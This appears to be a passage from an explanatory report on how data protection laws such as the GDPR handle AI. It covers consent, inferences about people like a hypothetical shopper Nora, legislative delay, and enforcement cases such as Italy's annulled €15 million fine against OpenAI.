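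This is a fair description of a computer centre in the 1970s, and in 2012 Birnhack thought it still fitted most technologies, but he named exceptions. Users of social networks publish information about their friends, who may never have dealt with the network. A border officer's scanner can compare a traveller's finger with a record on the passport's chip without a database. He concluded that technology-neutral legislation is largely a myth.

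The passport example is weaker than it looks, because the directive's requirement of an organised filing system applied only to manual processing. The directive therefore covered a computer's comparison of two fingerprints with or without a database. Birnhack accepts that the directive's scope held up well, and finds that its definition of processing easily covered radio tags and satellite location tracking, both of which spread after 1995. His criticism is that a law can cover an activity while its protections depend on a meeting between collector and individual that no longer takes place.

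Social networks are a better test, because the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on them. According to *AI Meets the GDPR*, the court held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook. It held that Fashion ID, an online clothes shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website, was also a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data. In an earlier case, *Breyer*, it held that a changing internet address could be personal data for a website that couldn't identify the visitor itself, because German law gave the website a way to obtain the missing information from the internet provider, for instance after a cyberattack. The court could apply the law to "Like" buttons and changing internet addresses without an amendment mentioning them.

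These rulings are the best support for the reply to Birnhack, partly supplied by Birnhack himself, that legislators never meant the principles to work alone. Authorities issue guidance on particular technologies and decide individual cases, and courts correct them. The reply is convincing about what the law covers but less so about whether the protections work. The fan page ruling applied to a business that used Facebook, but did nothing about the private user who tags a friend. And no guidance can give people a chance to refuse at the moment of collection if the collector never has any contact with them.

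### Who gets to adapt the law

The legal scholar Paul Ohm objects to neutrality on different grounds, arguing that it moves power away from the legislature. Ohm, a contributor to Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010), argued for surveillance laws that name the technologies they cover. By Birnhack's account, Ohm held that some technical differences justify different treatment, and that a specific statute limits the executive. On this argument, it is useful for a surveillance law to go out of date, because Congress then has to reconsider it in public instead of leaving officials to decide that an old power already covers a new technology.

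Naming specific technologies is much less useful in a data protection law than in a surveillance statute. A surveillance statute typically permits the state to intrude, so the state loses a power when the wording doesn't cover a new technology. Data protection law mostly restricts organisations, so the same gap leaves individuals without protection. Ohm's argument for specific wording still applies to the permissions inside data protection law, such as India's exemption for crime prevention, because general wording extends them to new technologies as easily as it extends the duties.

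Defenders of general wording usually reply that independent authorities and courts will complete the principles. This partly answers the worry that officials will extend their own powers, but it also concedes Ohm's main point, because authorities and courts are not legislatures. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard treat the drafting question as a choice about who decides how the law applies to new technology, because a legislature that writes neutral rules leaves that decision to later interpreters.

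Interpreters often decide by analogy, and a poor analogy can last. Crootof and Ard give the example of two treaties that put submarines under the same rules as surface warships, despite their very different capabilities and weaknesses. The treaties still technically bind the states that joined them. The same could happen with connected devices. If a company remotely disables a household appliance and someone is hurt, a court deciding the company's duties could compare the company to a repossession agent, a public utility or a landlord, and each comparison would lead to a different result. That case would concern negligence rather than data protection, but a court deciding who controls a doorbell camera's recordings could also choose among analogies, and could choose a poor one.

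### Neutrality towards what?

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, asked whether technology neutrality is as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie" and whether it achieves what legislators want from it. People who call for neutrality use the word in several senses.

Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, identifies a conflict between two of these senses. People who want a law to last want its rules to cover new products, while those who want it to leave room for innovation often want new products left out. A privacy campaigner and a technology company can therefore both ask for a neutral law while hoping for opposite results.

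Ojanen also doubts that technology-neutral laws age better. He examined nine policy documents, including the final text, on the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. He found that the act's departures from neutrality, such as its specific provisions for general-purpose AI models, made it more likely to cope with later developments. This is evidence against any simple rule that naming a technology makes a law obsolete, but it doesn't yet show much more than that, because the act entered into force only in August 2024 and AI was its subject from the beginning.

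Leaving the details to guidance and courts only partly answers Reed, because interpreters need to know which aim to pursue. The GDPR does better than a silent statute because its stated aim of preventing circumvention gives courts a reason to favour covering new techniques, whereas India's act gives an authority no such direction.

### What the view needs in order to be right

Many of these replies rely on guidance and courts, so the view is only as good as the guidance companies get. Guidance has to arrive while a developer can still change the design, but the EDPB's draft guidance on web scraping appeared more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Authorities also have to agree with one another. If the bicycle shop's repair model is lawful in one member state and unlawful in another, the EU again has the fragmentation that led it to replace the 1995 directive.

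Companies must then follow the guidance, which *AI Meets the GDPR* describes as not strictly binding, although it often has almost the authority of legislation. That authority depends on enforcement. Without enforcement, a cautious company spends money working out what an open standard requires, or gives up the project, while a less cautious competitor interprets the standard in its own favour and launches first.

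## The view that the laws rest on assumptions AI breaks

Prompt guidance and firm enforcement would fix many of the problems caused by general wording, but several legal scholars think the law would still fail on AI because its drafters relied on four assumptions that no longer hold. The drafters assumed that people can protect their own privacy if companies inform them and ask for consent, that companies know what they want data for when they collect it, that less data is better than more, and that the person harmed by a misuse of data is the person the data describes. If these scholars are right, adding the words "artificial intelligence" to a statute would change little, because the same unsuitable rights and duties would apply.

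### Notice and consent

These laws leave people to manage their own privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls "privacy self-management". To do it properly, a person has to read each company's notice, work out what the company might do with the data, decide whether to allow it, and later remember to object or ask for deletion. King and Meinhardt estimate that people would have to do this for hundreds or even thousands of digital relationships. In *A regulatory roadmap to AI and privacy*, Solove also describes companies that quickly rewrote their privacy notices so they could use people's data for AI, and he calls the resulting consent a fiction.

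Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy*, trace this approach to the scholar Alan Westin, who in 1967 defined privacy as people's claim to determine when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Much of the article interprets the fiction of Franz Kafka, whose characters submit to authority even when nobody forces them. Solove and Hartzog expect people to give up whatever control the law gives them, despite clear warnings, and then blame themselves. Fiction is poor evidence of how customers behave, but they also make an argument that doesn't depend on human weakness. An AI system assesses a person using patterns its developer found in millions of other people's data. Even a perfectly careful person controls only their own record, and removing it would leave the patterns almost unchanged.

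King and Meinhardt make a similar criticism of the rules on automated decisions. They compare notices about these decisions to labels on genetically modified food, since both leave consumers to judge a risk they may know little about. A job applicant who opts out of the software might get a human process that is more arbitrary or biased.

Defenders of the GDPR can reply that much of it works without any action by the individual. Consent is only one of six legal bases for processing personal data. A company must carry out an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk, and Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means building safeguards into a system from the start. These duties apply even if nobody reads a notice. In Europe, this is a good answer to the claim that the law leaves everything to the individual, but it is a weaker defense of American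 state laws modeled on Virginia's, which rely more on people opting out.

The reply doesn't settle who decides which uses of data are acceptable. King and Meinhardt object that without a common standard for impact assessments, companies can set their own and declare that they have met it. A poor assessment also has no consequences unless an authority has the power to act on it, and under the GDPR a company has to consult the authority only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce. GDPR assessments also tend to start from data that a company already holds, which may be too late to affect what it collects for training.

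### Fixed purposes and less data

Zarsky (2017) argued in *Incompatible*, before the GDPR applied, that the regulation conflicted with big data analysis, the search for patterns in very large collections of data. Two of the conflicts concern purpose limitation and data minimisation, because an analyst looking for unknown patterns often can't say in advance what the purpose is or which data are unnecessary. King and Meinhardt explain that almost any variable might turn out to reveal a reliable correlation, so companies collect data whose value is still speculative.

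Zarsky expected many of the GDPR's provisions either to become irrelevant quickly or to push analysts into less efficient methods, which would hold back innovation in Europe without necessarily giving people more privacy. Solove, by contrast, wants the law to demand more of companies, so a reform that satisfied one of them could easily disappoint the other.

Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016), in *Regime Change?*, had already offered a more hopeful reading. They thought the GDPR tightened the rules on collection but left some room for reuse, mainly through its rules on statistics. The GDPR presumes that statistical reuse is compatible with the original purpose, and it lets companies keep data for longer for that use. Member states may also restrict people's rights to see and correct such data or object to its use. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova argue that big data analysis qualifies because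 it relies on statistical methods, and that the rules cover for-profit companies.

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) examined how far this argument goes. Other commentators dispute both parts of it. Zarsky doubts that big data analysis would usually qualify for the GDPR's statistical privileges, and the German commentator Bertram Raum thinks those privileges exclude commercial purposes. A limit in the GDPR's preamble matters more for AI, as it bars the use of the statistical results, or of the personal data behind them, for decisions about any particular person. A supermarket could perhaps use the rules to learn which purchases go with pregnancy, but it would need an ordinary legal basis to apply that pattern to a customer. Wachter and Mittelstadt also question how anyone could enforce the limit once a company had sold its model.

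The statistics rules therefore answer part of Zarsky's objection to purpose limitation, but only for training. The flexible reading of compatible purposes that Sartor and Lagioia proposed to the European Parliament also helps answer it for training.

The objection to minimisation has become less convincing. King and Meinhardt cite a growing body of research in which developers got similar performance from smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Developers can also use federated learning, which trains a model across many devices or organisations without pooling the raw data. But regulators have no agreed measure of how much data is too much, so they can act confidently only in egregious cases.

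Minimisation also protects people less than it used to. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, points out that machine learning can extract insights from seemingly innocuous data, so people can't anticipate which of their data need protection. For example, a supermarket that keeps only a customer's last ten purchases may still have enough data to infer something the customer didn't expect to reveal.

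### A prediction about someone who never agreed

Suppose a supermarket chain asks its loyalty-card holders to help it build a model. Twenty thousand women give explicit consent for the chain to study their purchases, and tell it when they become pregnant. The model learns a pattern in what they bought during the early months of pregnancy. The chain then runs it on the purchases of Nora, another card holder, who ignored the invitation and has told nobody that she is pregnant. The model gives her a high probability of being pregnant, and the chain starts sending her offers for cots.

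Based on Wachter and Mittelstadt's analysis and later EU rulings, Nora has fairly strong rights over the prediction but almost none over the model that produced it.

| What Nora might want | The prediction about her | The model |
|---|---|---|
| To see it | Yes, though trade secrets can limit the explanation | No |
| To correct it | Yes, if she can show it is false | No |
| To delete it | Yes, if the chain had no lawful ground for making it | No |
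| To prevent it | Yes: the chain needs her explicit consent or another exception | No: the volunteers' consent was enough |
| To contest a decision that relies on it | Only if the decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects | No |

The right-hand column follows from how the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has treated the standards organisations use to judge people. In *Nowak*, the court held that exam questions were not a candidate's personal data, even though the examiners used them to assess him. Wachter and Mittelstadt offer an analogy. A patient's height is her personal data, but she gains no rights over the metric system when a doctor measures her in centimetres. Even if the model's weights contain personal data, which lawyers dispute, those data concern the volunteers and not Nora. If a volunteer withdrew her consent, the chain might have to retrain the model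 without her. With 19,999 others left, the retrained model would probably make the same prediction about Nora.

Her right to prevent the prediction depends on whether it counts as special category data, which was much less clear in 2019. Some commentators thought that ordinary data became sensitive only if a company intended to infer something sensitive from them. One gave the example of a pizzeria that delivers to a drug abuse centre. The pizzeria's order records would be health data only if it meant to draw conclusions about its customers' health. Others also required the inference to be reliable. Wachter and Mittelstadt rejected both conditions, because a company can treat someone badly based on an accidental or mistaken inference.

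The court has since largely agreed with them. In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian ethics commission that published declarations of private interests naming people's spouses or partners. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes the ruling that data are special category data if they can reveal sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction". In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that neither the company's aim nor the accuracy of the information matters. *Sensitive Data under the CJEU's Spotlight*, a commentary on these rulings by the law firm Baker McKenzie, concludes that the mere possibility of a sensitive inference triggers the prohibition. CEE Legal Matters' *Processing of Special Categories of Personal Data in the Pharmaceutical Industry* covers *Lindenapotheke*, in which the court later applied similar reasoning to online orders for pharmacy-only medicines. It held that the details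 a customer enters are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and might be for somebody else.

These rulings help Nora a great deal. The supermarket can't justify the prediction by its legitimate interests alone, and her purchases may themselves be health data if a pregnancy can be deduced from them. But the reasoning is hard to limit to cases like hers. According to Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data*, the judgment suggests that a shop that sells halal food or a politician's books now processes data about its customers' religion or politics. Wachter and Mittelstadt had predicted that the distinction between sensitive and ordinary data would stop being useful if companies could infer something sensitive from almost any data.

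Whether information counts as health data depends on the context, according to the CJEU's latest ruling on the question. The *Judgment of the Court* (2026), from 14 July, concerned the online publication of athletes' names, their doping bans and the reasons for them. The court held that such data are not necessarily health data, according to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026). But naming a particular substance may reveal an athlete's medical condition, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains. The blog also reports that health data can concern a person's past or future health. This matters for AI because a model that forecasts an illness describes a condition the person may not have yet.

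Nora has much weaker protection if the model predicts that she will soon run short of money. Financial circumstances are not a special category, so the supermarket could rely on its legitimate interests. Nora could object, but outside direct marketing the supermarket could try to show that it had compelling reasons to continue. It is also uncertain whether she could have the prediction corrected. She can disprove a pregnancy, but a forecast that she will default on a loan within five years is not yet true or false. According to Wachter and Mittelstadt, the court does not extend the right of correction to the content of opinions and assessments, whereas the EU's former working party of data protection authorities thought people could correct a forecast by supplying more information.

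Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because the law regulates what goes into an assessment much more closely than how the company makes it. Later rulings have narrowed the gap somewhat. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that a company claiming a credit-assessment algorithm as a trade secret must now give the information to an authority or court, which decides how much of it the person assessed may see.

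### Harm to people outside the data

Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that cases like Nora's are routine in the digital economy. Companies collect data about one person largely to learn about others who share some feature with them. Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the company that collects their data "vertical", and the relation between that person and everyone who resembles them "horizontal". Privacy law deals mainly with the vertical relation.

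In Viljoen's main example, officials photograph a tattoo on a prisoner named Adam. A company uses the picture to build software that recognises gang tattoos, and the police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. A stronger right for Adam to refuse would probably protect Ben too. In another version, Adam is a former gang member who regrets his past. He uploads the picture to a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it, hoping to help identify other members. Adam has now genuinely consented and the company uses the picture as he wished, but the consequences for Ben are the same.

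The law offers Ben slightly more than the example suggests. When the police scan his tattoo, they process his own data, and in the EU he would then have rights under the separate directive on policing. But he has no say beforehand in whether the company builds the tool, and neither does anyone else with that tattoo. Each person's interest may be weak, but their combined interest can be substantial. Viljoen recounts that in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people downloaded an app through which the firm obtained some 87 million Facebook profiles. The firm used the profiles to train a program that aimed political advertisements at users according to how likely they were to respond.

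Some harms don't fall on any identifiable person. King and Meinhardt mention heavier surveillance of particular groups and a growing sense that privacy is already lost because companies collect data constantly. Asking a company to delete a file can't restore a general expectation of privacy.

Impact assessments are the best available reply, because a company could use them to consider groups as well as individuals. The GDPR allows this but doesn't clearly require it. Article 35 requires an assessment where processing is likely to put the rights of "natural persons" at high risk, which could include Nora before the supermarket makes any prediction about her. But its list of what the assessment must contain refers to risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the company processes. Companies must also seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate". The supermarket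 could meet that requirement by consulting its 20,000 volunteers, when it should be asking people like Nora.

### What the critics would put in its place

Solove and Hartzog want the law to control organisations directly, regardless of what individuals choose. One of their proposals would treat large companies that hold personal data as fiduciaries, who must act in the interests of the people who trust them. The supermarket then couldn't use Nora's pregnancy against her, even if she had ticked a consent box. But a duty of loyalty to customers would do little to protect Ben, because he was never the tattoo company's customer.

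Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences" for predictions that invade privacy, damage reputations or support important decisions despite being hard to verify. Before making such a prediction, a company would have to explain why its data are an acceptable basis for it, why the prediction is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference, but the company would still make the final decision. The right would help Nora most with the forecast about her money, where present law is weakest.

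King and Meinhardt would keep more of the existing model. They want companies to collect data only from people who opt in, lawmakers to regulate the whole supply chain of training data, and intermediaries to exercise people's rights for them automatically. The opt-in rule and automated rights are meant to make individual control workable, which Solove and Hartzog consider hopeless. Neither measure addresses Viljoen's objection, in LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, that even "gold standard consent" lets a company use one person's data to profile others.

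Viljoen would therefore give decisions about data to democratic institutions that can weigh the interests of everyone affected. Such institutions could also approve valuable uses that depend on many people's data, such as tracking a disease. Deciding who gets represented is difficult, because nobody knows which people a model will affect until someone uses it.

No legislature appears to have adopted any of these replacements in full in 2025 or 2026. The EU's AI Act comes closest to what Solove and Hartzog want, because it restricts some uses of AI and forbids others without waiting for individuals to object. But the EU passed it in 2024 without replacing the GDPR. The act's first prohibitions began to apply in February 2025. Solove and Hartzog welcomed the act while warning against "AI exceptionalism", which means treating old privacy problems as peculiar to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and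 Privacy* (Solove, 2025) argues that privacy law is still the remedy, provided that legislators rebuild it.

King and Meinhardt describe a draft California rule that also went beyond individual control by prohibiting certain processing if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. Recent privacy proposals in Congress cover inferred data, but Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* finds that they still treat harm as arising from identifiable pieces of information. Under that approach, Nora would have rights over the prediction about her but not over the model.

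## The view that lawmaking and enforcement are too slow

Reforms like Viljoen's or Solove's would have to pass through a legislature, and some lawyers and officials think that is the main problem. They think it matters less what a law says about AI than whether anybody can pass and enforce it before the technology changes again. The Government of Canada (2026) made a similar argument when it introduced a new privacy bill in June 2026, pointing out that the existing law was more than 25 years old and predated deepfakes, algorithmic decision-making and AI at scale.

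### Acting early and acting fast

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is expensive and slow. Collingridge favored technologies and policies that people could correct later at low cost, rather than better forecasting, because such forecasts are so often wrong.

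Generative AI fits this account closely. In 2019 a developer could have left people's forum posts out of its training data at little expense, but few people outside the field saw a reason to ask for this. ChatGPT's launch made the reason obvious, but by then developers had already trained models on the posts and couldn't easily undo that training.

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, writes about a different difficulty, the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that law falls behind because many statutes assume that society and technology will stay roughly as they are, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at adjusting those statutes.

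Faster institutions would ease Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because a legislature that acts sooner knows less about what it is regulating. A hurried AI bill in 2019 would probably have covered credit scores and facial recognition but missed chatbots. A long delay is therefore not always a failure, since legislators may spend some of the time learning about the technology, though they may also spend some of it on disputes that have little to do with technology.

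### How long the laws took

| Measure | Start | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Proposal, January 2012 | Adopted April 2016, applied from May 2018 | 6 years 4 months |
| EU: ePrivacy Regulation | Proposal, January 2017 | Commission announced its withdrawal, February 2025 | 8 years 1 month, no law |
| US: federal privacy law | American Data Privacy and Protection Act, June 2022 | Lapsed January 2023; American Privacy Rights Act, introduced June 2024, lapsed January 2025 | 2½ years, no law |
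| Canada: replacement for PIPEDA | Bill C-11, November 2020 | Bill C-27, June 2022; Bill C-36, June 2026 | 5 years 7 months to the third bill |
| India: 2023 act | First draft, July 2018 | Passed August 2023, main duties due May 2027 | Almost 9 years |
| EU: guidance on web scraping for generative AI | ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | EDPB draft, July 2026 | Over 3½ years |

The GDPR took six years to go from proposal to application, including a deliberate two-year transition period that gave companies time to prepare. AI changed a great deal in those six years. The European Commission published its proposal eight months before a neural network won an image recognition contest and set off the boom in deep learning. By the time the regulation applied, Google researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on.

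The failed ePrivacy Regulation was meant to protect the confidentiality of electronic communications and of information stored on people's devices. Had it passed, the EU would have had a privacy law whose preamble expressly mentioned the Internet of Things and communication between machines. The Commission has since moved the rules on cookies, which the regulation would have covered, into its pending proposal to amend the GDPR.

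In the United States, a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Members disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws such as California's, and whether individuals should be able to sue. The same disputes arose over the 2024 bill. These disputes are much older than generative AI, and faster procedures would not have settled them.

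Canada's bills failed for more ordinary reasons. The Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* reports that the first died when the government called an election in 2021. The second died when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, two and a half years after the bill was introduced. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes the latest bill as still based on consent and the existing law's principles, so even if Parliament passes it promptly, it will disappoint critics who think individual consent can't work for AI. Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) also warns that companies may not have to comply for years.

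The last row of the table makes the EDPB look somewhat slower than it was, because the board adopted a general opinion on AI models in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. Two years is still a long time for a developer who had to decide in early 2023 what data to collect.

### Lobbying

Some of the delay was intentional. Texas and other US states sued Google over its advertising business, and their complaint, unsealed in October 2021, quotes a 2019 company memo. In it, Google said it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the ePrivacy Regulation and was working behind the scenes with other companies. The memo is unusually direct evidence that Google meant to delay the law, but weaker evidence that it succeeded, because lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success. The EU's national governments took four years just to agree on a negotiating position, and they were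 also arguing among themselves about how long telephone and internet companies should keep data for the police.

Lobbyists also tried to change the GDPR's content. Members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments to it. In 2013 LobbyPlag, a project run by journalists and privacy activists, compared the amendments with companies' position papers and found that members had copied some passages word for word.

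Companies don't always want delay, however, and their lobbying affects what a law requires at least as much as when it passes. Reuters reported in *Amazon wages secret war on Americans' privacy, documents show* (2021) that Amazon had drafted the bill that became Virginia's privacy act. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2021 and the governor signed it in early March, which made it one of the fastest privacy laws to pass anywhere, but it was also one of the weaker ones.

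### Authorities and courts

Once a law is in force, its effect depends on the authorities that enforce it. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Other authorities can object to its draft decisions, and the EDPB settles disputes between them. The rule spares a company from answering to some thirty authorities at once. It also concentrates the work in Ireland, where Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and many others have their European headquarters.

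PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) quotes an industry figure of about 175 staff at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, or one for every 30,700 residents. That ratio is misleading because the commission supervises how companies based in Dublin handle data about 450 million Europeans, or one official for every 2.6 million people. One complaint about Meta dates from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. More than six years later, in January 2025, the EU's General Court ruled against the commission over its refusal to investigate how Meta handled sensitive data.

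Small authorities have different problems. Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. It attributes the low number of fines partly to procedure, since defendants must submit paper originals and duplicates, which its staff then scan and send back. It has asked parliament to change the rules. Across Europe, 1.3% of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. A low rate of fines doesn't prove neglect, because authorities can settle many complaints with a letter or an order. Understaffing is better documented. In 2024 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff at data protection authorities in all 27 member states and heard widespread complaints that they lacked the resources to do their work.

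Appeals add years to enforcement. In a later article, PPC Land (2026) reports that European authorities have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and that courts have annulled or are still considering nearly 40% of that sum. Days before the Rome judgment on OpenAI, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine imposed on Amazon in 2021. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the authority had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault. The privacy group noyb calculates that companies have paid only 0.6% of the fines Ireland imposed on them. The share is low mostly because appeals are pending. A company without assets in Europe, such as the facial recognition firm Clearview AI, can also refuse to pay.

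Even simple cases move slowly. Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), the annual report of Italy's data protection authority (the Garante), describes a March 2018 order against a municipality that used biometric data to record when employees came to work. A court in Salerno upheld the order in June 2025, more than seven years later. The Garante also has a deadline for deciding complaints, but missing it has few consequences. A woman in Florence asked a court to declare that the Garante had exceeded its 12 months. Everyone agreed that it had, but the court dismissed her claim because she had not shown what she would gain from the declaration.

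The EU has responded with a regulation on procedure in cross-border cases. It was completed in December 2025 and applies from 2027. It generally limits investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex ones. During negotiations, critics warned that it could create about ten types of procedure and slow the authorities further.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other users' conversations. The Garante learned of it from the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there.

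The ban worked quickly. On 11 April the Garante suspended it in return for a list of improvements. Within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training, and an age check, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts. This happened less than six months after ChatGPT's launch, under a law that doesn't mention AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulators are generally too slow.

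The formal case took much longer. The Garante requested information twice during 2023, opened sanction proceedings on 26 January 2024 and held a hearing that April. On 2 November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. (*Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) dates the fine to 20 December, when the Garante announced it.) The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training its models, had given people poor information and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI had also not carried out a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023. The Garante now ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

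OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. Ireland's data protection authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante opened its sanction proceedings. Other national authorities investigating ChatGPT sent their files to the Irish authority. The Garante sent only the matters it considered ongoing and kept the infringements it considered finished.

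OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, accepted the first and annulled the whole decision. The GDPR has no express rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment while a case is open, so the judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante issued its decision almost nine months after Ireland had taken over, so it had no power to make it.

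The Garante replied that the opinion concerned only continuing infringements. The judge disagreed, partly because the EDPB had written that the question arises "mainly" with such infringements, which implies it can arise with others. She also objected that, under the Garante's test, a court would have to study the infringements before deciding who had the power to investigate them, although jurisdiction should be decided first.

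She did not consider the other nine grounds, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models or whether €15 million was a reasonable fine. WSGR, a law firm that represented OpenAI, announced the result as a win in a "landmark" case but did not claim that the court had approved the training.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority will take up the allegations. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects that it will, which would only move the case from Italy to Ireland. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, because an authority leads when a company is established in its country, and OpenAI was not established in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, the judgment removes Italy's power over these infringements and no other authority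 gains it.

Christakis and Monga's argument is strongest for the unreported breach. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach, and that deadline passed before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary existed. The argument is weaker for training, because OpenAI continued it after 2024 and Ireland can presumably investigate it from that point on. Christakis and Monga also worry that other companies will follow OpenAI's example. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all of those cases by having an establishment recognised a month before the first fine.

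The ruling leaves authorities' power to act quickly mostly intact. Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any authority take provisional measures within its own country when it sees an urgent need, even if another authority leads the case. The Garante could therefore impose another emergency ban like the one in 2023, but it would have to leave any fine to the Irish authority.

The judgment may not be final. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, but no appeal appears to have been reported since. Christakis and Monga would like the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question.

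The Garante has fined other generative AI companies, although Christakis and Monga call the annulled fine the only one ever imposed on a generative AI launch. In 2025 it fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, whose users chat with virtual characters, €158,000, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. The Garante complained, among other things, that Character Technologies had been late to appoint an EU representative. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies without an EU establishment, so the one-stop shop did not prevent the Garante from acting.

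### What Ireland obtained from Meta and X

Ireland's authority obtained its main results on AI training without a fine. In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It agreed in June to pause after intensive discussions with the authority. During the pause, the authority asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the EDPB issued that December. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum judges that the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original plan.

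The authority was tougher with X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 the authority applied urgently to the Irish High Court, the first time any lead authority had used this power against an AI system. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. It made the commitment permanent in September, and the case ended. But the undertaking covered less than three months of posts and did not settle whether such training was lawful. The authority opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025.

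These interventions came at the stage Collingridge thought most valuable, before Meta had trained its models on the posts, when it could still change its plans fairly easily. The interventions are the best evidence that authorities can keep up with AI when they act before training starts and the company has a large European business to protect.

Other companies can't rely on the concessions a regulator negotiates with one company. A small developer that wants to train on public posts can read about Meta's concessions, but it doesn't know which of them the law requires and which Meta offered to end the dispute, a distinction a court judgment would have made clear. Negotiation also works poorly with a company that is willing to leave the market. The Garante's ban on DeepSeek, which did not cooperate, has kept the service largely out of Italy without changing how DeepSeek trains its models.

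### Whether delay explains the silence on AI

Slow enforcement is a good explanation for the lack of precedent. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also began looking into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026 only the Garante had issued a final decision about its launch, and that decision no longer stood. The age of the law seems to matter less. Canada's federal law dates from 2000, yet Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset. They were also slow, taking about three years, but they decided the substance of the case, which no European court had done by then.

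Delay also partly explains why the statutes lack express rules on AI, because several of the failed bills covered it explicitly. The American bill of 2022 would have required large companies to assess the effects of algorithms that use machine learning or other AI techniques. Canada's first bill defined automated decision systems with examples such as deep learning and neural networks, and its second included a separate Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. If these bills had passed on time, both countries would have had such rules. The Canadian government has since scaled back its plans, and its 2026 bill contains provisions on automated decisions but no separate AI act (Gowling WLG, 2026).

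India's history is evidence against this view. A bill the government introduced in December 2019 classified biometric data, including facial images, as sensitive and required the regulator to set up a testing scheme for innovation in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, after a parliamentary committee recommended dozens of changes. It published a much shorter draft on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Parliament passed the final version in August 2023, within a week of its introduction.

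Bad timing may explain why India's act has no provisions on chatbots, but it can't explain why the act mentions neither facial images nor AI. The government's own earlier bill, which moved more slowly, mentioned both, and the government left them out of the act.

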